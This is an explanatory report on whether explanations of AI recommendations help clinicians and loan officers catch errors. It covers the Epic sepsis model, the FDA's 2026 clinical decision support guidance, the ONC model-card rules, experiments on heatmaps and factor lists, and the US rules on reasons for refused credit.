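Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients need treatment quickly. Many large US hospitals use Epic's electronic record software. Epic supplied a proprietary model that estimated each inpatient's risk of sepsis from data in the record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Hospitals could have it alert staff when the estimated risk passed a threshold. Epic gave its customers some documentation, but little about the model's accuracy was public.

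Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The model had a 0.63 chance of scoring a stay with sepsis above one without, where random scoring would give 0.5. Epic's documentation had put this figure between 0.76 and 0.83.

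A physician looking at a single alert could not have discovered any of this. She could confirm the patient's temperature and blood pressure in the record, and the alert might well look reasonable. Researchers found the weakness only by comparing thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. The basis of a recommendation includes both the facts about one patient and the evidence that the method works, and a clinician at the bedside can check the facts much more easily than the evidence.

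Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures are for the original version at one medical centre.

### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA explains how it reads the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. Software has to meet all four criteria:

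1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
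4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

Software that reads retinal photographs or mammograms fails the first criterion, even if it explains its output well. So does software that analyzes the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because those readings count as a pattern, whereas a single glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion.

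The fourth criterion in effect determines whether the regulator or the clinician is the main check on a recommendation. A product that fails it can still be sold, but as a medical device. The FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale, though this review may be limited. The American Medical Association (AMA) notes in its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) that the common route for low- to moderate-risk devices requires a product to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and does not always require clinical testing.

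### What the clinician should be able to see

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in other ways. Its recommendations cover most of what a clinician would need in order to disagree with the software.

| What the FDA recommends disclosing | Question it helps the clinician answer |
|---|---|
| Intended use, user and patient population | Is this patient one of those the tool is for? |
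| Required inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be | Did the tool have the right facts? |
| The general method, such as a guideline, an expert panel or a statistical model | How do these facts lead to this recommendation? |
| The data behind the method, and whether developers validated it on separate data | Did the data include patients like this one? |
| Results of clinical studies, including groups with untested or highly variable performance | How well does it work, and for whom? |
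| Missing, corrupted or unexpected values for this patient | What did the tool not know? |

Developers can put most of this information in the labelling, but the information in the last row has to appear with each recommendation. The FDA wants plain language whether or not the software is proprietary. A vendor can keep its code secret as long as it describes the method, the data and the results well enough for the intended user. The FDA also warns against overloading the reader and advises developers to put the information most important to the decision first.

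The recommendation on missing data is to report the gap, but it doesn't say when a tool should abstain. A tool could print "no potassium result" and still recommend a drug whose safety depends on potassium. The physician would then have to work out whether the missing value could change the drug recommendation. For a simple point score, software could check this for her.

Some developers may need to test whether users can follow the information, though such tests cannot show that a stated reason is accurate.

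### Automation bias and urgent decisions

According to the guidance, automation bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. The FDA argues that urgency makes this worse because the user has too little time to consider other information. It therefore treats software for urgent decisions as failing the fourth criterion, whatever the developer discloses. Software that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can stay outside active regulation, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA includes a sepsis alarm among its examples of devices, although the guidance does not name Epic's product.

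*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The objection to the evidence is fair, but the concern has better support than that article. In the experiment on respiratory failure, wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy even though no patient was waiting. However, the experiment did not vary the time available, so it does not show that urgency makes automation bias worse.

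Covington, another law firm, points out that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical, so the boundary is also vague. The test depends only on the decision, not on the clinician's workload. Choosing a long-term treatment for arthritis is not urgent, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no more time to check the software's reasons than a colleague in intensive care.

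### The change on single recommendations

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options, because the agency read the third criterion as excluding a specific output or directive. This was awkward when only one treatment made sense. The 2026 version keeps that reading. However, the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

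Cooley says such software can now count as "non-device". In the guidance, however, the FDA says only that it will not enforce its device requirements for these products. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, makes the same distinction and adds that a tool still fails if it shows one recommendation when other appropriate ones exist. In its reading, the FDA still expects a list of the appropriate options, but the list may have only one item.

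Neither Hardian Health nor Covington could find a test for deciding that only one option is appropriate. This matters to the clinician because the developer has already ruled out the alternatives. If a tool recommends one antibiotic on the assumption that the patient has no kidney disease, she needs to see that assumption to notice that a different drug would suit him better. With a list of options, she would have had at least a hint that other drugs might be suitable.

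### Two examples from the guidance

The FDA's clearest example of software that meets the fourth criterion recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and matches them to practice guidelines. The labelling states the purpose, users, patients and inputs, and describes how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Each output shows how the patient's details fit the guideline's criteria for each treatment option, and whether any expected input was missing.

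Suppose the software lists home dialysis for a man whose record still says he lives with his wife, who died last year. If the output shows "has help at home" as a criterion he meets, the nephrologist can see the mistake in seconds. She can also check whether the guideline includes that criterion.

Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is the FDA's counterexample. It reads the radiologist's report, not the images, so the first criterion is no obstacle. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs. The decision is not urgent. It is still a device, because the clinician cannot find out three things:

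- which facts the software took from the medical record and the radiologist's report
- whether the developers validated it on separate data, and how the cases were spread across sites, breast density, ethnicity and other important factors
- which variables had the most influence on the recommendation

If this tool ranked an extra ultrasound scan first for a woman with dense breasts, her doctor could not tell whether it had taken her breast density into account, or whether the 100,000 cases included many women like her. Knowing the size of the data set would not help the doctor with either question.

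The developers could fix all three faults by disclosing more. Even then, the doctor could not check the recommendation as thoroughly as the nephrologist, who can apply the guideline by hand and compare results. Nobody can do that with a model trained on 100,000 cases. The doctor can only confirm that the inputs are right and judge whether the evidence covers her patient.

In another pair of examples, the FDA accepts a tool that ranks cancer drugs and provides the full reports of the underlying studies. It rejects a tool for depression, partly because that tool does not provide such reports. The agency expects clinicians using the cancer tool to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies, but the guidance does not suggest measuring whether they open the reports.

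### Source attributes, and their removal

Another federal rule set out standard information for predictive tools in electronic records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the programme that certifies record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, so the certification criteria affect almost all hospitals.

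ONC (2024) revised the criteria for decision support in its HTI-1 rule. Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that the rule requires developers to provide detailed "source attributes" for predictive tools that they supply as part of certified software. ONC also calls this information an AI "model card". Healthcare Dive reported that selected users should be able to learn from it the tool's value, how to use it, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains and updates it. The rule was written for tools such as a sepsis model that a health record company supplies with its own certified system.

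In December 2025 ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would drop the model cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criteria unchanged.

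ONC published the final HTI-5 rule in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. The rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 originally proposed, but it keeps the proposed change to decision support, which takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

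Developers may keep publishing model cards voluntarily, and hospitals can require them by contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws may still apply to a predictive tool. A developer that wants to keep its software outside device regulation still has a reason to disclose the basis of the software's recommendations. But hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to do more of the vetting themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in later rules, including HTI-6, which could be proposed before the end of 2026.

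ONC's complaint about clinical utility is serious, because model cards cannot protect patients if nobody reads them. However, developers had been subject to the requirement for only a year when ONC proposed to end it, which is little time to show a benefit. A model card could also be useful without any clinician seeing it, if a hospital's purchasing committee used it to reject a poor tool.

### What clinicians ask for

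*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project paid for by the MPS Foundation, which funds research on patient safety. Clinicians held mock consultations with actors playing patients who might need insulin or a caesarean section. A simulated AI tool helped them in ways such as displaying risk figures, recommending a treatment or talking to the patient beforehand, and one arrangement had no AI. The researchers interviewed the clinicians afterwards. The AMA's guide, written with physicians from several specialties, lists questions for doctors to ask vendors. Both documents contain four kinds of request, which call for different remedies.

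Lawton and colleagues recommend that companies tell clinicians what a tool is for, where it was validated, what its training data leave out and what its decision thresholds are. The AMA wants to know whether a tool was tested in real clinics or only on old records, and how its performance varies between groups of patients. It treats "validated" without details, and "no notable biases" without figures for subgroups, as warning signs. Doctors should also ask what assumptions are built into a tool about the available data and the staff's capacity to act on its output. These questions would have helped a hospital considering the original sepsis model.

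Several clinicians in the British study wanted to know where a number or a recommendation came from. One worried that the tool had missed the context of a complicated case, and another said they would have taken extra time to consult guidelines. But some found the version with a long patient conversation too wordy, and one most trusted the tool that gave the least information. Lawton and colleagues conclude that designers should work with clinicians to find the right amount of detail.

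Clinicians generally preferred the version of the tool that showed relevant facts, such as the risk of uterine rupture, without recommending a treatment. They doubted that a recommendation could account for a patient's wishes, for example after a traumatic earlier birth. Lawton and colleagues also reject the idea that clinicians should defer to a tool as they would to a senior colleague. The AMA asks how far doctors can adjust a tool's clinical logic to local practice.

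**Protection from liability.** Clinicians in the study answered "me" when asked who would be liable if a patient came to harm. Lawton and colleagues agree that this is likely under current UK law, and warn that clinicians may become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults in the software. A clinician who rejects a recommendation and turns out to be wrong will have to justify the rejection in court. The researchers want developers to share liability with clinicians, and would keep recommendation systems out of use until product liability law has changed. They also cite a 2024 Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians had a clear understanding of who was responsible for an erroneous decision made with AI. This is consistent with the answers in the study, since clinicians can expect to be blamed without knowing what the law says.

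Better explanations would not reduce a clinician's liability and could increase it, because a vendor whose software displays the full basis for a recommendation can argue that the doctor had everything she needed to notice the mistake. A change in the law would not help her judge whether a particular recommendation is right.

Clinicians' preference for information over recommendations also calls for some caution, because it comes from interviews after simulated consultations and partly reflects fear of the courts. It may not match what helps patients. The software in the respiratory failure experiment displayed only scores, and wrong scores still led to worse treatment, so a score can influence a decision much as an instruction does.

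### Whether a busy clinician will check

The fourth criterion requires only that the software make a review possible. Several things can prevent a review from happening or from finding the mistake.

Time is the most obvious obstacle to checking alerts. At the threshold tested in Michigan, staff would have had to review about eight flagged stays to find one with sepsis. Many of the patients with sepsis were already receiving antibiotics, and only 183 of the flagged sepsis cases, or one for every 38 flagged stays, had not been treated promptly. If each review took five minutes, staff would have spent more than three hours for every patient the alert could have helped them treat sooner. After a few days, nurses might reasonably start to dismiss alerts without reading them.

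Reviewing the basis of an alert also cannot help when there is no alert, as in the 1,709 sepsis cases that the model missed at that threshold. The FDA's description of automation bias includes failing to act because no prompt appeared, but the disclosures it calls for mostly help with recommendations that do appear. To catch missed cases, clinicians would have to keep assessing patients as if the software did not exist, and it would then save them much less time than intended.

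Even a clinician who reads and understands the information may not use it well, as happened with the deferral message in the respiratory failure experiment. Experiments on explanations can test whether displaying reasons beside a prediction works any better. The white paper gives some reason for doubt, because Lawton and colleagues found that recommendations could add to clinicians' mental workload when they tried to trace the reasoning. Those clinicians were in a study and knew that researchers would ask them about the tool afterwards.

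The premise is most plausible where a check is short and concerns something the clinician knows better than the software. The nephrologist needs only a moment to see that her patient no longer has help at home. The premise is least plausible for the evidence behind a model, which would take hours to read and is the same for every patient. A hospital can examine that evidence once, before it buys the model, and then test the model on its own past patients, as the Michigan researchers did. The AMA's guide suggests something similar by including the question of whether the vendor or the hospital will monitor a tool after installation. A small practice has too few patients for such a test and probably nobody to run it, so it would be hurt most if vendors stopped publishing the model cards that ONC no longer requires.

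## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that a clinician who can review the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by showing one group a prediction and another group the same prediction with reasons. The most useful tests include wrong predictions, because an explanation that leads people to follow correct predictions may also lead them to follow wrong ones.

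Explanations come in several kinds, and each lets the user check something different.

| Explanation | Example | What the user can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image region | The software colours the lower left lung beside a pneumonia score of 72 | Whether that region could show the disease | What the model detected there |
| List of influential factors | "Debts raise the estimated risk by 2 points; payment history lowers it by 4" | Whether the facts are right and the weights plausible | Whether the model should have used other facts |
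| Statement of what would change the result | "With debts $200 a month lower, the result would be approval" | Whether the debts on file are correct, and how close the case is to the limit | Whether the limit is sensible |
| Link to a source document | "Income $5,000 a month: see payslip of 31 March" | Whether the payslip shows that income | Whether that income justifies the recommendation |

Producing a factor list takes some arithmetic because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes the two most common methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP averages a fact's effect over the different orders in which the facts could be given to the model. Suppose the average applicant has a 6% risk of default. Adding this applicant's debts first raises the estimate to 9%, adding her payment history first lowers it to 3%, and adding both brings it to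 4%. Her debts add 3 points or 1 point, depending on the order, and SHAP reports the average of 2. Her payment history subtracts 3 or 5 points, an average of 4, and 6 + 2 − 4 gives the final 4%. LIME instead runs slightly altered copies of the application through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

Both methods describe the model rather than the world, so someone could become very good at predicting the AI's output without getting any better at predicting the truth. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), an experiment on statements of what would change a result, measures the two skills separately by asking participants to estimate both the AI's prediction and the true value.

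### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Before their study of deferral messages, Jabbour and colleagues tested image explanations on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023, and JAMA published the results in 2023. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD, in two cases without AI and then in six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the model's scores and 226 to see the scores with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that influenced the score.

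The scores came from a standard model in three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news release by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

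The table adds each change to the baseline. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, scores and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
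| Biased model, scores and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or restored more than half of what was lost, but they clearly did not bring it back to the baseline. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

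Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. But for such a heatmap to protect a patient, a clinician has to know that the coloured area influenced the score, recognise that it has nothing to do with the disease, conclude that the score is worthless, and then diagnose the patient herself. The second step is hard when the model relies on low bone density, because the map marks the bones without indicating that the model is using them as a sign of age. A physician who trusts the software might suppose that it has found something in the ribs that she missed. Even if she dismisses the score, the heatmap doesn't show what is wrong with the patient. Radiologists might have done better, since they read X-rays all day, but the experiment tested the people who decide on treatment.

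### Later medical experiments

Heatmaps have also added little when the AI was useful. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In another, 118 non-experts rated explanations of what would change the result higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than two other kinds of explanation. However, people can trust an explanation more without making better decisions.

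*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a positive result, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made participants follow it more often would therefore have improved their accuracy.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated working paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports the effects of explanations separately for correct and wrong advice. In the experiment, 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital each assessed 15 cases with advice from GPT-4. Some got only a diagnosis or a set of probabilities, and others also got an explanation, such as "diagnosis A because of symptoms X, Y and Z". Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The advice was right 73.4% of the time, but students who saw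 explanations acted as if it were right 88% of the time in the cases where it was correct and 79% of the time in the cases where it was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues put the net gain at 3.2 points, but this seems to leave out the losses. Correct advice contributes 0.734 × 4.3, or about 3.2 points, and wrong advice takes away 0.266 × 4.6, or 1.2 points, which leaves a gain of about 1.9. If q is the share of advice that is correct, explanations improve average accuracy when:

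q × 4.3 > (1 − q) × 4.6

This holds for any q above about 52%, if the two effects don't change in size. The paper's warning about uncertain students needs a similar correction. These students gained 13.8 points from explanations of correct advice and lost 14.4 from explanations of wrong advice. If the AI was right as often for them as for everyone else, explanations helped them by about 6 points on average, more than they helped the students as a whole.

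Hospitals need to consider more than average accuracy, because the harm from a few confident mistakes may outweigh the benefit of many small improvements. Khanna and colleagues propose explaining only the advice in which the AI has high confidence. The AI would still give low-confidence advice, but without an explanation. This approach depends on good calibration just as much as withholding the advice would.

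### Credit decisions with planted mistakes

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has tested whether explanations help people find particular faults. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were applying for credit. Participants saw a profile, a decision and an explanation, and accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

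Of the five decisions, one approval and one rejection were correct, and the other three were wrong rejections:

- The algorithm had used a record of a debt collection account, but the applicant's profile showed no such account.
- It had relied only on debt collection accounts and ignored favourable facts, such as an income of £180,000.
- It had failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

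Participants could confirm the first mistake by comparing two entries. For the other two, they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning made sense.

The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them. A second group saw a list of the factors the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. A third group saw that list with sources and averages, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's result and the other groups' differences from it in percentage points.

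| Outcome | All data (control) | Factor list | Factor list with sources and averages | The same plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Wrong data noticed | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Reliance on one factor noticed | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored facts noticed | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Confident of challenging mistakes | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

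All these differences except the zero were statistically significant. Factor lists helped people slightly with the data error, made them worse at noticing bad reasoning, and left them more confident. On the two correct decisions, every group was right more than 90% of the time.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the algorithm had followed it instead of whether the reasoning was sound. For example, if a rule rejects anyone with a recent debt collection account, a participant might confirm that the applicant has one and accept the rejection without thinking about the £180,000. The large extra loss from the decision rule is consistent with their suggestion. A plainer explanation might therefore not have helped the clinicians with the biased model either, since these participants overlooked an unsound reason even when the display stated it in words.

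Belton and colleagues suggest that people noticed the data error more easily in a shorter list. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review, describes an earlier experiment with a similar result. In that experiment, 1,250 online workers predicted apartment rents with a model's help, and showing them more data made them worse at spotting unusual apartments and correcting the model's mistakes.

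The overall accuracy in the credit experiment is weak evidence about real lending. Because three of the four rejections were wrong, someone who challenged every rejection without reading it and accepted the one approval would have scored 80%, more than any group that saw a factor list. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation is better than none. Its participants acted as applicants in an invented situation, and an underwriter who sees hundreds of files might know better which facts to look for.

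### Investors who overruled good predictions

Bauer and colleagues included a group that saw predictions without reasons. In their first study, 607 laypeople each started with 10 units of money and decided whether to lend it to a borrower. Participants doubled their money if the borrower repaid and lost it all if not. They saw ten of the borrower's traits, such as patience and competitiveness. The borrowers were real people who had already chosen, in an earlier study, whether to repay.

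| Stage | Predictions only | Predictions with factor lists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions before any help | 60.3% | 60.7% |
| 20 decisions with AI help | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| 10 decisions after the help ended | 62.7% | 56.5% |

The factor lists reduced accuracy because they made investors reject good advice. Coloured bars showed that high competitiveness counted strongly against a borrower, but the model sometimes still predicted repayment because the borrower's other traits outweighed it. Among the most competitive borrowers, investors with factor lists overruled 46.5% of these favourable predictions, compared with 21.2% for investors who saw only the predictions. Investors with factor lists were right about these borrowers 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the other group. In effect, investors with the lists counted competitiveness twice, since the prediction already accounted for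 it.

Investors kept avoiding competitive borrowers after the AI help ended, so the explanations had also changed how they judged people on their own. The explanation bars reinforced an existing tendency, because even before any AI help, investors lent to the most competitive borrowers 56.3% of the time, compared with 69.5% for others. The bars also showed that agreeableness hardly mattered. Investors relied on it less while they could see this, but went back to their old habit afterwards.

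The second study found a similar pattern among 153 German property professionals who estimated apartment prices. Those who saw explanations changed their beliefs about the value of features such as a balcony by an average of €299 per square metre, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions. Explanations had about 50% more influence when they supported what the professional already believed. These figures measure changes in belief, not accuracy, but they show that a list of factors can influence even experienced professionals. Whether that is good depends on the model, because a loan officer could learn something true about borrowers from it or have a prejudice confirmed.

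### When people prefer not to see the reasons

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or applicants who were not White, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment tended to look at the predictions and avoid the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan hid the demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial.

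*Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Loan officers at a bank may have the same incentive as Chan's participants, because they may later have to answer for any reason they have read.

A second experiment removed the question of fairness. An AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to find out whether the gap had caused the rating. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could discount the rating if the gap had caused it, but they were willing to pay 25.6% less for it. They were willing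 to pay more only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. Any benefit from explanations may therefore depend partly on what employers tell staff to do with them.

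### When checking is cheaper than starting again

One argument about these mixed results is that an explanation helps only if it makes checking an answer take less effort than working it out afresh. If a physician has to examine the X-ray as thoroughly as she would without the software, the explanation saves her no effort. Under time pressure, she will probably accept the output or ignore it.

Cheapness alone is not enough, however, because the check must also reveal mistakes. Let V be the cost of checking, k the share of errors that the check reveals, e the software's error rate, L the cost of an error and S the cost of solving the case from the beginning. If the user solves a case correctly whenever the check reveals an error, checking costs less than accepting everything when:

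V < e × k × (L − S)

Suppose the software errs in 10% of cases, an error costs 100 and solving a case costs 10. Accepting every output then costs 10 per case on average, the same as solving every case. Checking outputs lowers this average only if the cost of a check, V, is below 9k, where k is the share of errors the check reveals. If a glance at a payslip costs 1 and reveals 80% of errors, the average falls to 3.8. If reading a heatmap also costs 1 but reveals only 10% of errors, the average rises to 10.1.

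In the credit experiment, factor lists helped people find only the data error, which was easier to check than the faults in the algorithm's reasoning. The gain was small, but 92% of the control group had already noticed the error. Chan's example of the borrower with the employment gap is similar, because the explanation would let a loan officer check the rating against one fact that she knows and the AI does not.

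*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) argues that explanations help because experts can compare them with what they know, then follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Its title states a positive result, so this can evidently work for experts on some tasks. Jabbour's clinicians were also experts, and their heatmaps took only seconds to look at, yet the heatmaps gave no clear protection. The argument holds only if the effort of checking includes learning what a heatmap means and what a highlighted bone implies.

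Explanations evidently persuade people and direct their attention whether or not people can check them. Factor lists made people worse at noticing bad reasoning, and investors with factor lists rejected good predictions. If explanations affected decisions only by helping people check the AI, those useless for checking would have left decisions unchanged. Persuasion could also account for the positive results, because when a model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it will raise average accuracy, including a false explanation. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that high stated confidence was enough to make people follow the AI more and report less mental effort, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the forms of assistance.

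By this argument, links to source documents are the most promising kind of explanation, because opening a payslip is much quicker than reassessing a loan. None of these experiments tested such links. Links would reveal only factual errors, and an underwriter who finds that every figure matches its document might then trust a bad rule more.

### Reasons to explain besides accuracy

An explanation can be worth giving even if it does not improve the average decision. An applicant who learns that a debt collection account counted against her can have the record corrected if it is wrong, and many countries legally require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Chan's participants used explanations to reject a recommendation they considered unfair. This cost the lender money, so their decision would count as a failure if it were judged only by repayment.

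Valuers may find an explanation useful because of the evidence it contains. *Comparables XAI* (2026) explains a property valuation by showing similar homes and adjusting for the differences step by step, and it improved lay users' understanding. Five property professionals interviewed for the study were open to using AI. One hoped it would find more comparable sales than he or she could, but distrusted the hypothetical homes that the system inserted between two real ones, because nobody had ever bought them. A valuer can look up a real sale and use it even if the AI's estimate is wrong.

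Explanations may also be more useful to the people who test a model than to those who use it. A physician who sees one heatmap over a patient's ribs cannot tell whether it means anything. But if a hospital runs the model on 1,000 old X-rays and finds that it highlights bone in most patients over 80 but in few younger ones, it has good reason to suspect that the model is using age. The hospital can then compare the model's error rates in the two age groups before any clinician sees a score.

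## What finance law requires when an application is refused or cannot be decided

Lenders in the United States and the European Union must explain a refusal to the applicant, whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate. Fewer rules deal directly with applications for which the software gave no answer, so a lender has to use the rules on refusals and missing documents to work out what it may do next.

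### Reasons for a refused loan in the United States

In a hypothetical example, a woman asks a US lender for $8,000 to replace her car. The lender's scoring model gives her 54 points, below the pass mark of 60, and the lender refuses. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, gives the lender 30 days from receiving her complete application to notify her. The letter must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender has 30 days to reply to such a request. If the letter gives no reasons and she doesn't ask, she may never find out why the lender refused.

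Section 1002.9 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation requires a lender to give the principal reasons for refusing an application. Citing internal policy or telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. According to the CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would find it odd. The CFPB considers giving more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

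The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders who refuse an application to disclose any credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. Those factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so disclosing them does not satisfy Regulation B.

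### Two accepted methods can give different reasons

With a points-based score, the lender has to work out which factors lowered the applicant's score most. The CFPB's comments describe two methods, both of which compare her points on each factor with an average. The reasons for refusal are the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. One method uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses the average of all applicants.

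| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Her gap | Average, all applicants | Her gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 28 | +2 | 45 | −15 |
| Debts relative to income | 12 | 22 | −10 | 24 | −12 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 11 | +1 | 13 | −1 |
| Total | 54 | 61 | −7 | 82 | −28 |

Her debts are her only real shortfall compared with applicants who narrowly passed, because most of them had patchy payment records too. Compared with all applicants, her largest shortfall is her payment history, followed by her debts.

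Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either approved method. This gives them a good deal of freedom, since the two approved methods can produce different results.

The choice affects what the woman does next. If the letter mentions only debts, she may pay some off and reapply within months. That is useful advice because late payments can stay on a US credit report for seven years. But suppose her payment record is poor only because the credit bureau has mixed her up with someone else. The letter would give her no reason to check, even though correcting the error might add 15 points and bring her to 69, well above the pass mark.

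More complex models have the same problem. SHAP, which averages a factor's effect over different orders, also measures each effect from a starting point. If a lender uses applicants who were only just approved as the starting point instead of the average applicant, the same model and application can produce a different list of reasons.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Many lenders use the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, one of which has a checklist of more than twenty reasons. If none of these reasons is the factor the lender used, ticking the closest one does not satisfy the rule. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

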